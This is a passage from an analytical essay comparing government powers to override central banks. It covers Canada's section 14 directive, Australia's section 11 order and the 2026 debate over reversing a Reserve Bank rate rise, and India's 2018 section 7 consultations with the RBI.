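Siklos tried to establish whether Coyne's critics were right about interest rates, using figures that the Bank could have seen at the time. Statisticians later revised the output figures heavily. The boom of 1956, for example, looked considerably stronger in the data available in 1960 than it had in 1957. Siklos therefore collected the national accounts as published at successive dates, which economists call vintages, and estimated the Bank's behaviour separately for each one. The equation he used is a Taylor rule:

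i = ρi₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(α + βπ + θy)

Here i is the short-term interest rate this quarter, i₋₁ is last quarter's rate, π is inflation, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below its sustainable level. A high ρ means that the Bank changes rates slowly. The coefficients β and θ measure how strongly it eventually responds to inflation and to the output gap. Siklos reads α as the steady-state real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

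The estimates from the late 1957 and late 1959 vintages suggest that the Bank reacted unusually strongly to the output gap. The estimate of α is 11% in the late 1959 vintage, against a median of just over 4% across all vintages. Siklos concludes that policy was too tight for "essentially 2 quarters", after which the Bank quickly reversed course.

The 11% should not be taken literally, because Bank Rate never rose much above 6% in those years and each estimate rests on only a few dozen quarters of data. The estimated responses to the output gap are also least precise in the two vintages that count most against Coyne. The Bank let interest rates fluctuate more than the Federal Reserve did between 1958 and 1960, but Siklos finds no sign that the Bank was aiming for lower inflation than the Federal Reserve, and he borrows the Scottish verdict of "not proven".

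H. Scott Gordon, the economist who organised the letter to Fleming, based his own case on sharp falls in the money supply in late 1957 and 1959. Siklos replies that the monetary base, which a central bank controls more directly, fluctuated much less. The public may have wanted to hold less money.

If Siklos is right about the timing, Fleming asked Coyne to resign more than a year after the last of the excessive tightening. A power to direct the Bank would have helped the economy only if Fleming had used it in 1957 or 1959, relying on the same unreliable figures the Bank had. But in 1959 he was still saying that monetary policy was the Bank's responsibility.

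### Dual responsibility

Louis Rasminsky, Coyne's deputy, would not take the governorship until the government's ultimate responsibility for monetary policy was clear. The principle he set out became known as dual responsibility. The Bank is ordinarily responsible for monetary policy, but if the government disapproves of it, the government has "the right and the responsibility to direct the Bank", a phrase Chant quotes from a biography of Rasminsky.

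A minister who dislikes the Bank's policy must then either openly instruct the Bank to change it or accept the policy and answer for accepting it. The minister can no longer claim, as Fleming did, that the policy is wrong but not the minister's responsibility. The governor also cannot claim authority equal to the government's.

Coyne had never claimed that. He said in 1961 that the government "must be supreme in all fields of economic policy", and that a governor who could not in good conscience carry out its monetary policy had a duty to resign. But he and Fleming had no procedure for settling their dispute. Because Fleming could not give him an order, Coyne could truthfully say that he had not disobeyed one.

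Rasminsky proposed such a procedure to the royal commission on banking that Fleming had announced in his 1961 budget. The commission, under the Ontario judge Dana Porter, reported in 1964, and Parliament put the procedure into the Act in 1967.

### What section 14 requires

The section has three subsections in Justice Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985). The first requires the minister and the governor to consult regularly on monetary policy and its relation to general economic policy. Coyne and Fleming had conducted much of their dispute by letter.

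The second subsection allows the minister to give the governor a written directive if they disagree despite the consultations. The minister must first consult the governor again and obtain the approval of the Governor in Council, which in practice means cabinet. The directive must be "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period", and the Bank must comply.

Under the third subsection, the government must publish the directive at once in the Canada Gazette, its official journal, and lay it before Parliament within 15 days. If Parliament is not sitting, the government has until the fifteenth day on which either House sits again.

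Suppose the Bank intends to raise its policy rate from 3% to 3.5% and the minister thinks this would cause a recession. After failing to persuade the governor, the minister could get cabinet's approval and direct the Bank to keep the rate at 3% until 31 March. Canadians could read the directive in the Gazette almost immediately, and the Bank would be free to raise the rate in April. A directive to "give more weight to jobs" would probably be too vague. It would also let the minister take credit for good results and blame the Bank for bad ones, which the requirement for specific terms seems designed to prevent.

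| Question | Canada, section 14 | United Kingdom, section 19 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A difference of opinion that consultation has not resolved | The public interest and extreme economic circumstances |
| Who decides? | The finance minister, with cabinet's approval | The Treasury |
| What does it cover? | Monetary policy | Monetary policy |
| How long does it last? | The period stated in the directive, with no maximum | Three months at most |
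| Who must be told? | The public at once, and Parliament within 15 days | Parliament, after the Treasury makes the order |
| Must the legislature approve? | No | Yes, both Houses within 28 days, not counting recesses |

On paper, the Canadian power is much broader of the two. A minister could give a directive lasting several years, or renew a short one repeatedly. Parliament can debate a directive, but section 14 gives it no vote. The Senate, which stopped the government in 1961, could not stop a directive today. The section also doesn't require the minister to publish reasons or the Bank to publish a reply, whereas the equivalent Australian procedure puts both sides of the argument before parliament.

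### Why a directive would probably end in a resignation

The 1967 Act does not require a governor who receives a directive to resign. According to Siklos, Rasminsky's idea ideally included an expectation that the governor would resign, but Parliament left it out of the law. The expectation survives as a convention, though accounts of it differ slightly. Nankivell and Chant write that a governor who disagrees with a directive must resign. In *Don’t Take It for Granted* (2025), a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl say that a directive is understood to trigger the governor's immediate resignation.

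In practice the two versions differ little. A minister needs a directive only when the governor has heard the government's case and still refuses to change course. A governor who stayed after receiving one would have to carry out a policy he or she had just rejected, and defend it to investors who knew about the rejection. Those investors would reasonably wonder whose view the next decision reflected, whereas resigning would make clear that the policy is the minister's.

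This discourages the government from issuing a directive. It has to name the policy it wants and explain why the governor resigned rather than carry it out. It must also find a successor who will accept the job on those terms, while investors are deciding whether to sell Canadian bonds. A minister who is only mildly unhappy with interest rates will not think a directive is worthwhile.

A governor also has a lot to lose from a directive. Governors serve during good behaviour, so a minister cannot dismiss one for disagreeing, and Kronick and colleagues expect that any attempt would be slow and might end up in court. A directive gets round this protection, so a governor who pushes a dispute that far risks losing both the argument and the job. Coyne could campaign publicly because the government had no lawful instruction to give him. His successors have good reason to settle disagreements during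 the regular consultations and to threaten resignation only over serious ones.

However, a government that wanted a more pliable governor could abuse the convention by issuing a directive simply to provoke a resignation. The Act would allow the governor to respond by complying and staying until the directive expired.

### A power no minister has used

Chant wrote in 2022 that the directive had never been used, and nothing published since suggests otherwise. In November 2025, Kronick and colleagues discussed how to reform the power and mentioned no use of it. A minister could not have issued a directive secretly, because it must be published in the Gazette. After the current governor, Tiff Macklem, signed a joint letter supporting the chair of the US Federal Reserve, the Canadian news site The Logic reported him as saying he had seen no "serious challenges" to the Bank's independence.

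Part of this record is less impressive than it looks, because Canada returned to a fixed exchange rate from 1962 to 1970, which left little independent monetary policy to direct in the first three years after 1967. John Crow, governor from 1987 to 1994, has also suggested that a government considered using the power at least once.

Crow fell out with an incoming finance minister, Paul Martin, over inflation targeting. Siklos credits the clearer Act with keeping that dispute far calmer than Coyne's. But Crow's seven-year term was also about to expire, and Gordon Thiessen succeeded him in 1994. A minister who can wait for a governor's term to end does not need a directive. The prospect of reappointment also gives ministers some informal influence, since Canadian governors may serve a second term.

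Politicians can also complain about the Bank's decisions without using a directive. In September 2023 the finance minister and three provincial premiers commented publicly on the Bank's decision to hold its policy rate at 5%. Dual responsibility does not prevent such comments, but under Rasminsky's principle a minister who criticises a rate in public and issues no directive is still responsible for that rate.

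### Whether so costly a power provides accountability

A power with such serious consequences is of little use against ordinary mistakes. Suppose the Bank keeps interest rates half a point too high for six months. Some people will lose their jobs, but no government would lose a governor and risk a fall in the currency to correct an error of that size, and the Bank knows this. On this view, saying that a silent minister has "accepted" the Bank's policy is a legal fiction, since the minister never had a realistic alternative.

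Chant answers that the directive is meant to be hard to use, because an easy override would destroy the Bank's credibility. Other arrangements deal with smaller errors. The government and the Bank agree on an inflation target, currently 2% within a range of 1% to 3%, and renew the agreement every five years. The next renewal is due in 2026. The Bank publishes a full account of its policy four times a year, and its governor appears regularly before committees of both Houses.

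This is a good answer for single decisions but a weaker one when the Bank makes small errors in the same direction for several years, because it does not have to change anything in response to reports and hearings. The government would then have to wait for the next renewal or the end of the governor's term. Even when unused, the directive still improves accountability in one respect. Voters in 1961 could not tell whether to blame Fleming or Coyne for high interest rates, but since 1967 a finance minister has had no legal excuse for blaming the Bank.

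Kronick and colleagues worry more about a reckless government than a reckless governor. They consider four options:

- Leave section 14 alone. A parliamentary committee under John Manley recommended keeping the power in 1992.
- Abolish it and rely on dismissing the governor, which could mean months of legal uncertainty.
- Allow a directive only after the Bank has missed its inflation target for some time and the governor has explained why in writing. Parliament would first have to put the target into the Act, which does not mention it.
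- Require the minister to bring the directive to Parliament as a motion before issuing it.

They prefer the last, because the opposition could question the minister and investors could react before the directive took effect. A bad market reaction might persuade the government to drop the directive. But in a crisis that reaction could do harm, because investors would sell while the Bank was still following the policy the minister wanted to stop. Britain's section 19 avoids this because Parliament votes only after an order has taken effect.

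## Australia: the Treasurer's power to overrule the Reserve Bank

In 1930 and 1931, Australia's central bank refused to finance the government's plan to soften the Depression, and ministers had no legal way to overrule it. Parliament gave the government that power in 1945, and it survives in section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959. The government can dictate the Reserve Bank's policy if it accepts responsibility for the result and puts both sides' arguments before Parliament. No government has used the power. Jim Chalmers, the Treasurer (Australia's senior economic minister), tried to abolish it in 2023 and gave up in 2024. In November 2026, a think tank called on his government to use it.

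### The Commonwealth Bank's refusal

The central bank was then the Commonwealth Bank. James Scullin's Labor government took office in October 1929, as the Depression was beginning, and its Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to increase public spending to create jobs. The bank's chairman, Sir Robert Gibson, refused to lend him the money. The economist Steven Hamilton told a Senate committee that the government had no recourse (Parliament of Australia, *Views on the bill*). The government tried to issue £18 million of new notes by act of Parliament, but the Senate, which Labor did not control, rejected the bill. The government cut its spending instead, and lost the December 1931 election.

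Supporters of section 11 cite this as a case of unelected bankers defeating an elected government. The government was also asking its central bank to finance a deficit, which legislators usually want to prevent when they make central banks independent, because it tends to cause inflation. In 1931, however, Australian prices were falling.

Ben Chifley, who had been a minister under Scullin, was Prime Minister when Parliament created the power in 1945. Robert Menzies defeated him in 1949 after campaigning against Labor's plan to nationalise the private banks, but kept the power when his government set up the Reserve Bank in 1959, as the pensioners' advocacy group CPSA recounts in *Section 11 keeps the Reserve Bank's economic wizardry in check*. The original text of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1959) preserved the Commonwealth Bank as a corporation and changed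 its name, so the Reserve Bank is legally the same body that turned Theodore down.

### From disagreement to order

The procedure has hardly changed since then. Under the current *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), it has six steps.

1. The government and one of the Bank's boards disagree about whether one of that board's policies serves "the greatest advantage of the people of Australia". Before anything else happens, the Treasurer must try to settle the matter with the board.
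2. If they cannot agree, the board must immediately give the Treasurer a statement about the disagreement.
3. The Treasurer may then make a recommendation to the Governor-General, the monarch's representative, who acts on ministers' advice and may make an order that determines the Bank's policy.
4. The Treasurer tells the board what the policy is. The Treasurer must also tell it that the government accepts responsibility for the policy and will take whatever action it considers necessary as a result.
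5. The board must put the order into effect and, if the order requires it, keep it in effect.
6. Within 15 sitting days, the Treasurer must lay three documents before each House of Parliament: the order, a statement by the government and the board's own statement.

The first step requires only that the Treasurer disagree with the board about what is best for Australians, whereas a British chancellor can use the equivalent power only in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasurer does not have to show that the board has departed from its mandate. The Act also sets no minimum period for trying to agree, so a determined government could probably get from the first step to the fifth in a few days.

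The second step protects the board. Its members write their statement before the government makes an order, and the Treasurer must later give Parliament a copy, so Parliament receives the board's reasons in its own words rather than the minister's. In Canada, a governor who receives a directive has no statutory right of reply and would probably resign. An Australian governor who disagreed with an order might feel less need to resign, because Parliament would receive the board's objections anyway.

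Because the government accepts responsibility in the fourth step, ministers who ordered the Bank to hold interest rates down while demand was too strong would also have to consider whether to raise taxes or cut spending to restrain demand. They could decide that no action was needed, since the Act refers to action "if any", but they could not blame the Bank when inflation rose.

Publication can take longer than 15 calendar days because Parliament usually sits for only four days a week, in blocks of a week or two, and breaks from early or mid-December until February. A Treasurer who obtained an order just after the last sitting of the year might not have to table the documents until March. Everyone would notice at once if the order changed the cash rate, the short-term interest rate that the Bank sets, but an order forbidding an increase would be easier to conceal for a while.

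Section 11 does not give either House a vote on the order once the documents arrive, and it sets no limit on how long the order can last. British directions lapse after three months at most, and a Canadian directive must name a period, but an Australian order could run for years. The wording of section 11 covers policies of the Bank's Monetary Policy Board, its Payments System Board and its Governance Board, which runs the organisation. An order could cover financial stability as well as interest rates, because the Monetary Policy Board sets the Bank's policy on both.

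### The case for abolition

In 2023, a government-commissioned review of the Reserve Bank recommended abolishing the power, as the first item on its list (recommendation 1.1). The Australian Citizens Party (2024), a minor party that opposed the repeal, complained that neither the review's terms of reference nor its issues paper had mentioned the power. Chalmers accepted the recommendation, and his bill reached the House of Representatives in November 2023.

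Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, gave the Senate committee several reasons for repealing the power. No government had ever used it, and he claimed that comparable countries had nothing like it. He also said that it belonged mainly to ministers, although Parliament should have the last word, and that the review was proposing other ways to make the Bank more transparent and accountable.

The international comparison was the weakest of these arguments. Luke Yeaman, a senior Treasury official, told the committee that the executive had no override in Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States or the European Union. The list in the Parliament of Australia's account leaves out Britain and Canada, which both have an override and whose systems of government closely resemble Australia's. De Brouwer could fairly have called the British power much narrower than section 11, but Canada's directive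 is about as broad.

The lack of use did not settle the matter either. Hamilton replied that the section could still matter in a national crisis or a serious dispute, just as a fire extinguisher is worth keeping in a house that has never burned. (Whether disuse shows that a power is redundant is a general question about overrides.)

The reviewers also wanted to affirm the Bank's independence. An override power can damage a central bank's credibility even if no one uses it, and Barro and Gordon's argument about wage-setters applies especially to a power that has no emergency test. But the evidence from Australia does not suggest the damage was large. Renee Fry-McKibbin, another reviewer, told the same committee that the Bank was fit for purpose and had a strong international reputation. The Bank had earned that reputation while section 11 was in force.

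The review's supporting evidence included a working paper that both supporters and opponents of the Treasurer's power could cite. The Australian Citizens Party pointed out that *Central Bank Independence Revisited* expressed doubt that more independence is always better, and favoured cooperation with the government over full political independence where necessary. But it also argued for protecting central banks' operational independence in monetary policy, which an order on interest rates would take away.

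### Why so many people wanted to keep it

Much of the opposition to the repeal came from people who had worked with the power or studied it. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the Reserve Bank, called section 11 a "politically demanding process" that a government would use only in the rarest circumstances. Peter Costello, a former Treasurer from the conservative Liberal Party, said the central question was whether Parliament should keep its sovereignty over monetary policy. The economist John Hawkins thought the section struck the right balance, and he and Selwyn Cornish recommended passing the rest of the bill without the repeal.

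Matt Grudnoff of the Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank, saw the issue as democratic as well as economic. He argued that an elected government answers to the public for the economy, so it should prevail in a serious dispute with an unelected board. De Brouwer accepted that elected people should have the last word. He said that the panel would "vehemently object" to removing Parliament's power to override the Bank, but that it was unhealthy to turn every such dispute into a confrontation between ministers and the Bank. Yeaman said that without section 11, the Treasurer and the Governor would talk, and if they could not agree, Parliament could legislate.

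The disagreement was therefore about whether a government should need a new act of Parliament to overrule the Bank. Macfarlane thought this would be dangerous in a crisis, because ministers would rush through "hastily put together legislation" instead of following an existing procedure. The committee's report does not discuss the possibility that the Senate would block the government, as it did when Scullin turned to Parliament in 1931. Australian governments seldom control the Senate, so if only Parliament can overrule the Bank, the opposition or a small party can often block a justified override as well as a mistaken one.

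Richard Denniss, also of the Australia Institute, argued that repeal could make the Bank less independent, because a government with no open way to overrule the board would be tempted to pressure its members in private. Under section 11, voters can see who chose the policy and whom to blame. Yeaman rejected this argument because Parliament could still legislate. Denniss was right that ministers would find private pressure easier than passing a new law, but it is already easier than using section 11. The section gives an honest government a better procedure for overruling the board, but it cannot stop a less honest one from pressuring members in private.

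Bernie Fraser, another former governor, had a different concern about the bill, fearing that the new Monetary Policy Board would become "a committee of supernerds" with too little experience outside monetary theory. This is somewhat relevant to section 11 because Grudnoff expected a board of academic economists to have more disputes with governments. Michele Bullock, the current Governor, told the committee that the repeal was a matter for the government and Parliament.

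### What Parliament did in 2024

Labor did not have a majority in the Senate, so Chalmers needed votes from either the Greens or the Coalition, the conservative opposition. Both opposed the repeal. The Coalition also objected to the new board structure. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* called for the existing board members to become the Monetary Policy Board, so that the people setting interest rates would not change during an inflation crisis.

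In August 2024 Chalmers retreated, offering to keep the power but limit it to "emergency situations", according to The Point's *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise*. An emergency test, which Parliament did not adopt, would have brought the Australian law closer to Britain's section 19.

The Treasurer still has the power to overrule the Reserve Bank. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024), which became law on 29 November 2024 and took effect on 1 March 2025, repeals only subsection (1) of section 11. According to AustLII's pre-reform copy of the section, *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy*, that subsection only required the Bank's boards to keep the government informed of their policies. The new Act puts a similar duty in a separate section, 11A. Subsections (2) to (7),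 which contain the override, remain in force. Some legal notes say the reform removed the power, repeating a claim from summaries of the original bill.

The argument is still visible in the Act's numbering. The list of amendments skips item 2 and Part 2, presumably because Parliament removed them. Part 1 is still headed "RBA's independence", although it leaves the override in place.

A new section, 25AK, gives members of the Monetary Policy Board "complete discretion" and frees them from direction by anyone, including the government, but it is "Subject to this Act" and therefore to section 11. In practice, it forbids instructions outside the formal procedure. It also prevents the Treasurer from telling the Secretary to the Treasury how to vote. The Secretary, the department's most senior official, has one of the board's nine votes but sits on the board as an individual.

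In a change that attracted less attention, the reform also gave the board a different test from the one the government applies under section 11. Under the 1959 Act, the board had a duty to direct monetary policy to "the greatest advantage of the people of Australia", the same test the government applied when the two disagreed. The 2024 Act replaced that duty. The Monetary Policy Board must now choose the policy that, in its own opinion, best contributes to price stability and full employment, and the Bank as a whole must promote the prosperity and welfare of Australians "both now and into the future". Section 11 still has the old wording, so a government could now accept that the board had done its job faithfully and still overrule it on the ground that some other policy would be better for the country.

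### The rate rises of 2026

The Reserve Bank raised the cash rate five times in 2026. The fifth rise, on 3 November, took it from 4.6% to 4.85%, the highest level since 2008. The Monetary Policy Board voted six to three for the rise. According to Head Topics' *RBA Governor Michele Bullock Focuses on Renters Amid Inflation Risks*, the minority wanted to stay at 4.6% and warned that the economy was close to a tipping point, beyond which further tightening could slow growth sharply and put more people out of work.

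Figures released about two weeks later strengthened the minority's case. Unemployment rose from 4.7% to 4.9% in October, a level the Bank had not expected until the last quarter of 2027. Employment fell by 43,500.

The Australia Institute, which had defended section 11 in 2024, then called on the government to use it. Its chief economist, Greg Jericho, told The Point, a news site the institute publishes, that he wondered what would ever justify using the power if "the risk of an avoidable recession" did not. The institute's petition, *Overrule the RBA's latest rate rise and steer Australia away from recession!*, calls for the cash rate to return to 4.6% before the board's next meeting, on 8 December. It had 4,297 signatures at one point in the early weeks of the campaign.

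The institute argues that interest rates are the wrong tool for the Bank to use against this inflation. War in the Middle East has pushed up oil prices, and the institute calculates that fuel accounts for 32% of the rise in consumer prices since February. It names data centre construction as another cause. Australian interest rates cannot lower the world price of oil, and the institute doubts they will stop technology companies building. On this view, higher rates only take money from households that are already spending less. The petition cites bank economists who put the chance of a recession at 50%.

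### The case against overruling the Bank

Bullock agrees that the Bank cannot influence the price of oil. On the day of the November rise, she said the Bank was raising rates to deal with "domestic capacity pressures", meaning that Australians were trying to buy more than the economy could produce, and not because of oil's direct effect on inflation. Head Topics' *Albanese Signals Spending Cuts After RBA Raises Rates to 4.85 Per Cent* also quotes her as saying the Bank was not looking to cause a recession if it could avoid one.

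The institute's own figures partly support her. If fuel caused 32% of the rise in prices, other things caused about two-thirds of it. Data centres also add to domestic demand, and they compete with house builders for electricians and concrete. The Bank cannot stop the oil price from rising, but it can try to make room for data centres by reducing other spending. Much of their equipment is imported, which reduces the room they need.

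Inflation had also been above the Bank's target band of 2% to 3% for about five years and stood at 4.3%, according to Head Topics' *RBA Faces Pressure as Inflation Expectations Hit 5.3 Percent*. Consumers expected 5.3%. They usually overestimate inflation, so the level matters less than the rise. Andrew Hauser, the Deputy Governor, was more worried about employers, a growing share of whom regarded inflation of 3% or 3.5% as normal. Some wage agreements let workers negotiate an extra payment when inflation reaches 3.5%. If the government cut interest rates then, employers and unions might reasonably conclude that it had given up on the target.

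The immediate gain from an override would be modest. According to the petition, the average owner-occupier's mortgage is $731,000. A quarter of a percentage point on that sum is about $1,800 a year in interest, which matters to a household but would not by itself prevent a recession. But investors might demand higher interest on long-term loans to the government, and perhaps to everyone else, if they thought ministers would now intervene whenever rates became unpopular.

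However, the Bank could still be wrong that demand is excessive, in which case the November rise was a mistake. In Head Topics' *RBA urged to cut interest rates on December 8 as unemployment rises*, a group of economists and former board members argue that excess demand should show up in the labour market but does not. Unemployment had risen from 4.1% to 4.9%, and most of the effect of the earlier rate rises was still to come. Wages had grown by 3% to 4% a year for two years, and much of the recent growth made up for past inflation.

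But this group wants the Bank itself to correct the mistake by cutting rates in December. The group's case depends largely on figures the board did not have when it voted. New information is a much better reason for a board to change its mind than for a government to overrule it before it can reconsider.

### The government's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese treated the November rise as a reason to look for savings in the budget. Like Chalmers, he blamed international events for much of the inflation, and he attacked the Coalition for opposing some of his proposed savings. He did not say the board had made a mistake. Bullock described the usual division of labour the same week, saying that she does not instruct ministers on taxes and spending and that "they do not tell me what to do with interest rates".

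Neither minister appears to have answered the institute's call. Supporting it would be awkward for Chalmers, who tried to abolish the power two years earlier. He would also have to tell Parliament in writing why this board, whose external members the Treasurer appoints, could not be trusted with a quarter-point rate decision.

Bullock held her position after the unemployment figures, telling a dinner of business economists on 1 December that she expected demand to grow slowly and that unemployment would have to rise to relieve the pressure on prices. National accounts released the next day showed growth of only 0.3% in the September quarter. Head Topics' *Australia Economy Growth Stalls as RBA Hikes Rates*, which reports both events, wrongly states that the Bank had raised rates again that week. The board was not due to meet until 8 December, and most economists expected it to leave the cash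 rate unchanged.

### Whether the government could lawfully reverse the November rise

The petition misstates the law in two ways. It claims the government can overrule the Bank when the Bank's decisions "fail" to promote Australians' prosperity and welfare. The reference to prosperity and welfare comes from the Bank's overall objective, and section 11 does not require any failure. The petition also asks Parliament to overrule the Bank, but the Act gives that power to the Treasurer and the Governor-General. Parliament could pass a law to change the cash rate, but under section 11 it only receives the documents.

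Under the correct test, the government could not yet have obtained an order in early December because it had not declared any disagreement with the board. The opinions of the institute, the signatories and the three dissenting members do not count for this purpose. The board decides by majority, so its policy was the rise to 4.85%. If Albanese and Chalmers privately thought the rise was wrong, they would first have to tell the board and try to reach agreement.

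Ministers could meet that condition quickly. Unemployment had reached 4.9% about a year earlier than the Bank forecast, growth was weak, and a third of the board had opposed the decision. A government could honestly conclude from those facts that a rate of 4.85% was not to the greatest advantage of Australians, or just as honestly conclude the opposite from five years of inflation above the target band. Section 11 leaves that judgement to ministers without specifying how much weight to give to jobs or prices.

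If the government only ordered the Bank to lower the cash rate to 4.6%, the board could comply and then raise it again at its next meeting. To prevent that, the government would have to order the Bank to keep the rate at 4.6% for some time. It would then have to decide when to withdraw the order, and whether to change it if inflation rose to 5% or unemployment to 6%. Overruling a single decision could therefore leave ministers setting the cash rate for months.

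The emergency test that Chalmers offered in 2024 would probably have ruled out the institute's request. Unemployment of 4.9% and an even chance of recession are bad news, but few people would call them an emergency. Under the current Act, ministers can still make the order, but they would have to defend it in Parliament alongside the board's statement, with inflation at 4.3%.

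## India: the 2018 consultations under section 7

Section 7 of the Reserve Bank of India Act 1934 lets the Indian government direct the central bank (RBI) whenever the government considers this necessary in the public interest. The government only has to consult the bank's Governor first. In 2018 it opened consultations under the section, apparently for the first time, in a dispute over bank regulation, credit and the RBI's reserves. Newspapers reported that it had "invoked" the power, and the Governor, Urjit Patel, resigned that December. The government does not appear to have issued a direction then or since, but it obtained part of what it asked for.

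### What section 7 provides

A single sentence, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 7(1) in The Reserve Bank of India Act, 1934* (1934), grants the power. After consulting the Governor, the central government may "from time to time" give the RBI such directions as it considers "necessary in the public interest". The British Treasury must now meet a much stricter test to direct monetary policy. Section 7 sets no limit on how long a direction lasts, gives Parliament no vote, and, unlike the Canadian and Australian laws, does not require the government to publish a direction.

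The wording of section 7 closely follows section 4 of the Bank of England Act 1946. India adopted it in 1948, in the law that nationalised the RBI.

In the text published by ICAI, the Indian accountants' institute, the rest of section 7 puts a Central Board of Directors in charge of running the RBI, "subject to any such directions" from the government. The Governor has similar general powers unless the board's regulations provide otherwise. Since the government appoints the Governor and the other directors, ministers who can persuade the board may not need to issue a direction.

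It is less clear what a direction can cover. The section is headed "Management", and BloombergQuint, a business news site, quoted the view that it is essentially about managing the RBI. On that reading, ministers could tell the RBI how to run itself but might not be able to dictate the rules it sets for commercial banks. Peter Thorneycroft met a similar obstacle in Britain in 1957. Business Standard's *Stressed assets can govt give directions to RBI on policy and regulations* presents the opposite view, that directions can cover regulation and policy. However, no government had issued a direction on either by August 2018. Most Indian statutes that set up a regulator contain a similar clause.

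### Consultation and direction

Section 7 has two stages, and much of the confusion about 2018 comes from using the word "invoke" for both.

Suppose the finance ministry writes to the Governor on 1 October, cites section 7 and asks for his views on letting weak banks lend more. He replies a week later that this would be unsafe. The government has now consulted him, but the RBI is still free to keep its rules, change them or offer a compromise. It has a legal duty to comply only if the government then issues a direction. The government doesn't have to issue one, and the section sets no deadline for deciding.

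A letter that cites section 7 still differs from an ordinary letter of complaint because, as both sides know, once the Governor has replied, the government has met the only procedural condition for issuing a direction.

### The power producers' case

The argument about section 7 began in the Allahabad High Court with *Independent Power Producers Association of India vs Union of India*, a case about unpaid loans to power stations. Chief Justice Dilip Bhosale gave one of the two opinions, and Varma (2018) gave the other.

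On 12 February 2018 the RBI had issued a circular that required banks to act as soon as a borrower missed a payment. If the borrower owed at least 20 billion rupees, its lenders had 180 days to put a rescue plan in place. If they failed, they had another 15 days to begin insolvency proceedings. For companies already in default on 1 March, the 180 days ended on 27 August, the day of the ruling.

The RBI was in a hurry, its lawyers told the court, because bad loans at state-owned banks had grown from 2.51% of their lending in March 2010 to 11.46% in March 2018, and the government had put 2.73 trillion rupees of new capital into those banks over about a decade. The power companies replied that the state had caused much of their trouble. A state company controlled their coal supply, and state-owned distributors bought their electricity and often paid late. The companies argued that insolvency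 would leave a power station's new owners with the same problems.

The government's position was unclear. The finance ministry had told a parliamentary committee that earlier schemes for restructuring bad loans had failed. In two of them, fewer than a fifth of eligible borrowers had taken part, and one had a success rate close to zero. In court, however, the government's lawyer supported giving the power companies another 180 days, while agreeing with the aim of the circular. He would not say whether ministers were considering a direction.

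The power companies argued that the government might soon issue a direction under section 7, so the court should suspend the circular in the meantime. Rakesh Dwivedi, for the RBI, described section 7 as the statutory mechanism for resolving differences between the RBI and the government. He said there was no conflict because the government had not used it. This resembles the Canadian principle that a minister who issues no directive has accepted the central bank's policy. The argument was risky for the RBI because it gave ministers who did disagree a reason to start the procedure.

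The judges refused to suspend the circular but told the government to decide whether to consult the RBI. Varma wrote that the government "must no longer remain ambivalent or inert" and could not contradict the RBI in court while remaining undecided about consulting it. Bhosale doubted that the government could issue a direction yet, because Parliament had not accepted the committee reports on which it would be based, but he saw nothing to stop the government from opening consultations at any time. The court ordered the government to consider starting the consultation process and to conclude it within 15 days, by 11 September.

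The court therefore did not order or expect a direction. Varma said that if the government thought an industry needed special treatment, it should advise the RBI, which could then judge whether a change was justified. Section 7 does not mention disagreements, but Varma thought Parliament may have enacted it to deal with them. He left open how far the government's powers extend to banking regulation, which falls under a separate Act of 1949.

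### The government's letters

Most legal experts thought ministers were unlikely to go further and issue a direction, according to The Wire's *Modi govt has invoked never used powers to direct RBI governor*. Subhash Chandra Garg, then the senior official for economic affairs at the finance ministry, said a high-level committee would decide whether to use section 7 to help the power companies.

The letters that followed covered much more than power stations. Zee Business' *RBI Governor Urjit Patel refuses to answer questions over spat with* cited RBI sources as saying that the government had sent three letters before 10 October, containing nearly a dozen demands, and that the RBI had answered them within a week. Somesh Jha's *Government vs RBI* reported that the government used the letters to seek consultations under section 7 and hinted that it might issue directions.

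The consultations mainly concerned the supply of credit and the RBI's restrictions on weak banks. Eleven state-owned banks were subject to what the RBI calls prompt corrective action, a set of limits on lending and other business that apply when a bank has too little capital or too many bad loans. The government wanted the RBI to relax those limits. It also wanted more credit for small businesses and more cash for non-bank lenders, which depend on banks and markets for much of their funding. The RBI thought concessions would set a bad precedent.

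Ministers also wanted to review the RBI's reserves. Each year the RBI passes its surplus to the government after setting aside what it thinks it needs to cover losses. A parliamentary reply reproduced by TaxTMI, a tax news site, shows that the transfer fell from about 659 billion rupees in 2015–16 to 307 billion in 2016–17, then recovered to 500 billion. According to a news report from August 2018, the government believed the RBI was holding 3.6 trillion rupees more capital than it needed, about seven times the latest transfer.

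The start date of the consultations is uncertain. Editorji's *PM Modi compared ex RBI guv Urjit Patel to a snake*, a summary of Garg's 2023 book, puts the decision to use section 7 before Prime Minister Narendra Modi's meeting on 14 September. That would fit the court's deadline of 11 September, and the demands about weak banks and credit could have followed in later letters. Patel attended the meeting with two of his deputies. Garg thought Patel's presentation on the economy was alarmist.

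### The quarrel becomes public

On 26 October one of those deputies, Viral Acharya, made the dispute public in a Mumbai lecture, *On the Importance of Independent Regulatory Institutions* (2018). He began with the story of a governor who had resigned over a government's demand for reserves, but he did not mention section 7 or the letters.

In December 2009 the Argentine government decreed that its central bank must hand over $6.6 billion to help pay public debt, claiming that the bank had $18 billion in "excess reserves". The bank's head, Martín Redrado, refused to transfer the money, and the government tried to dismiss him by a second decree. He left at the end of January 2010. Within a month, the yield on Argentine government bonds and the cost of insuring them against default had both risen by about 2.5 percentage points.

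Acharya argued that central banks can look further ahead than governments, which think about the next election. Relaxing capital rules or hiding bad loans helps the economy at first and causes a crisis later. He named three areas in which the RBI's independence was still weak: its limited powers over state-owned banks, the rules for sharing its surplus, and a proposal for a separate payments regulator. He said a government that ignored such warnings would "sooner or later incur the wrath of financial markets".

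The Argentine comparison fits the argument about reserves better than the argument about legal powers, because Argentina's government issued binding decrees and tried to sack the governor, while India's government had only sent letters.

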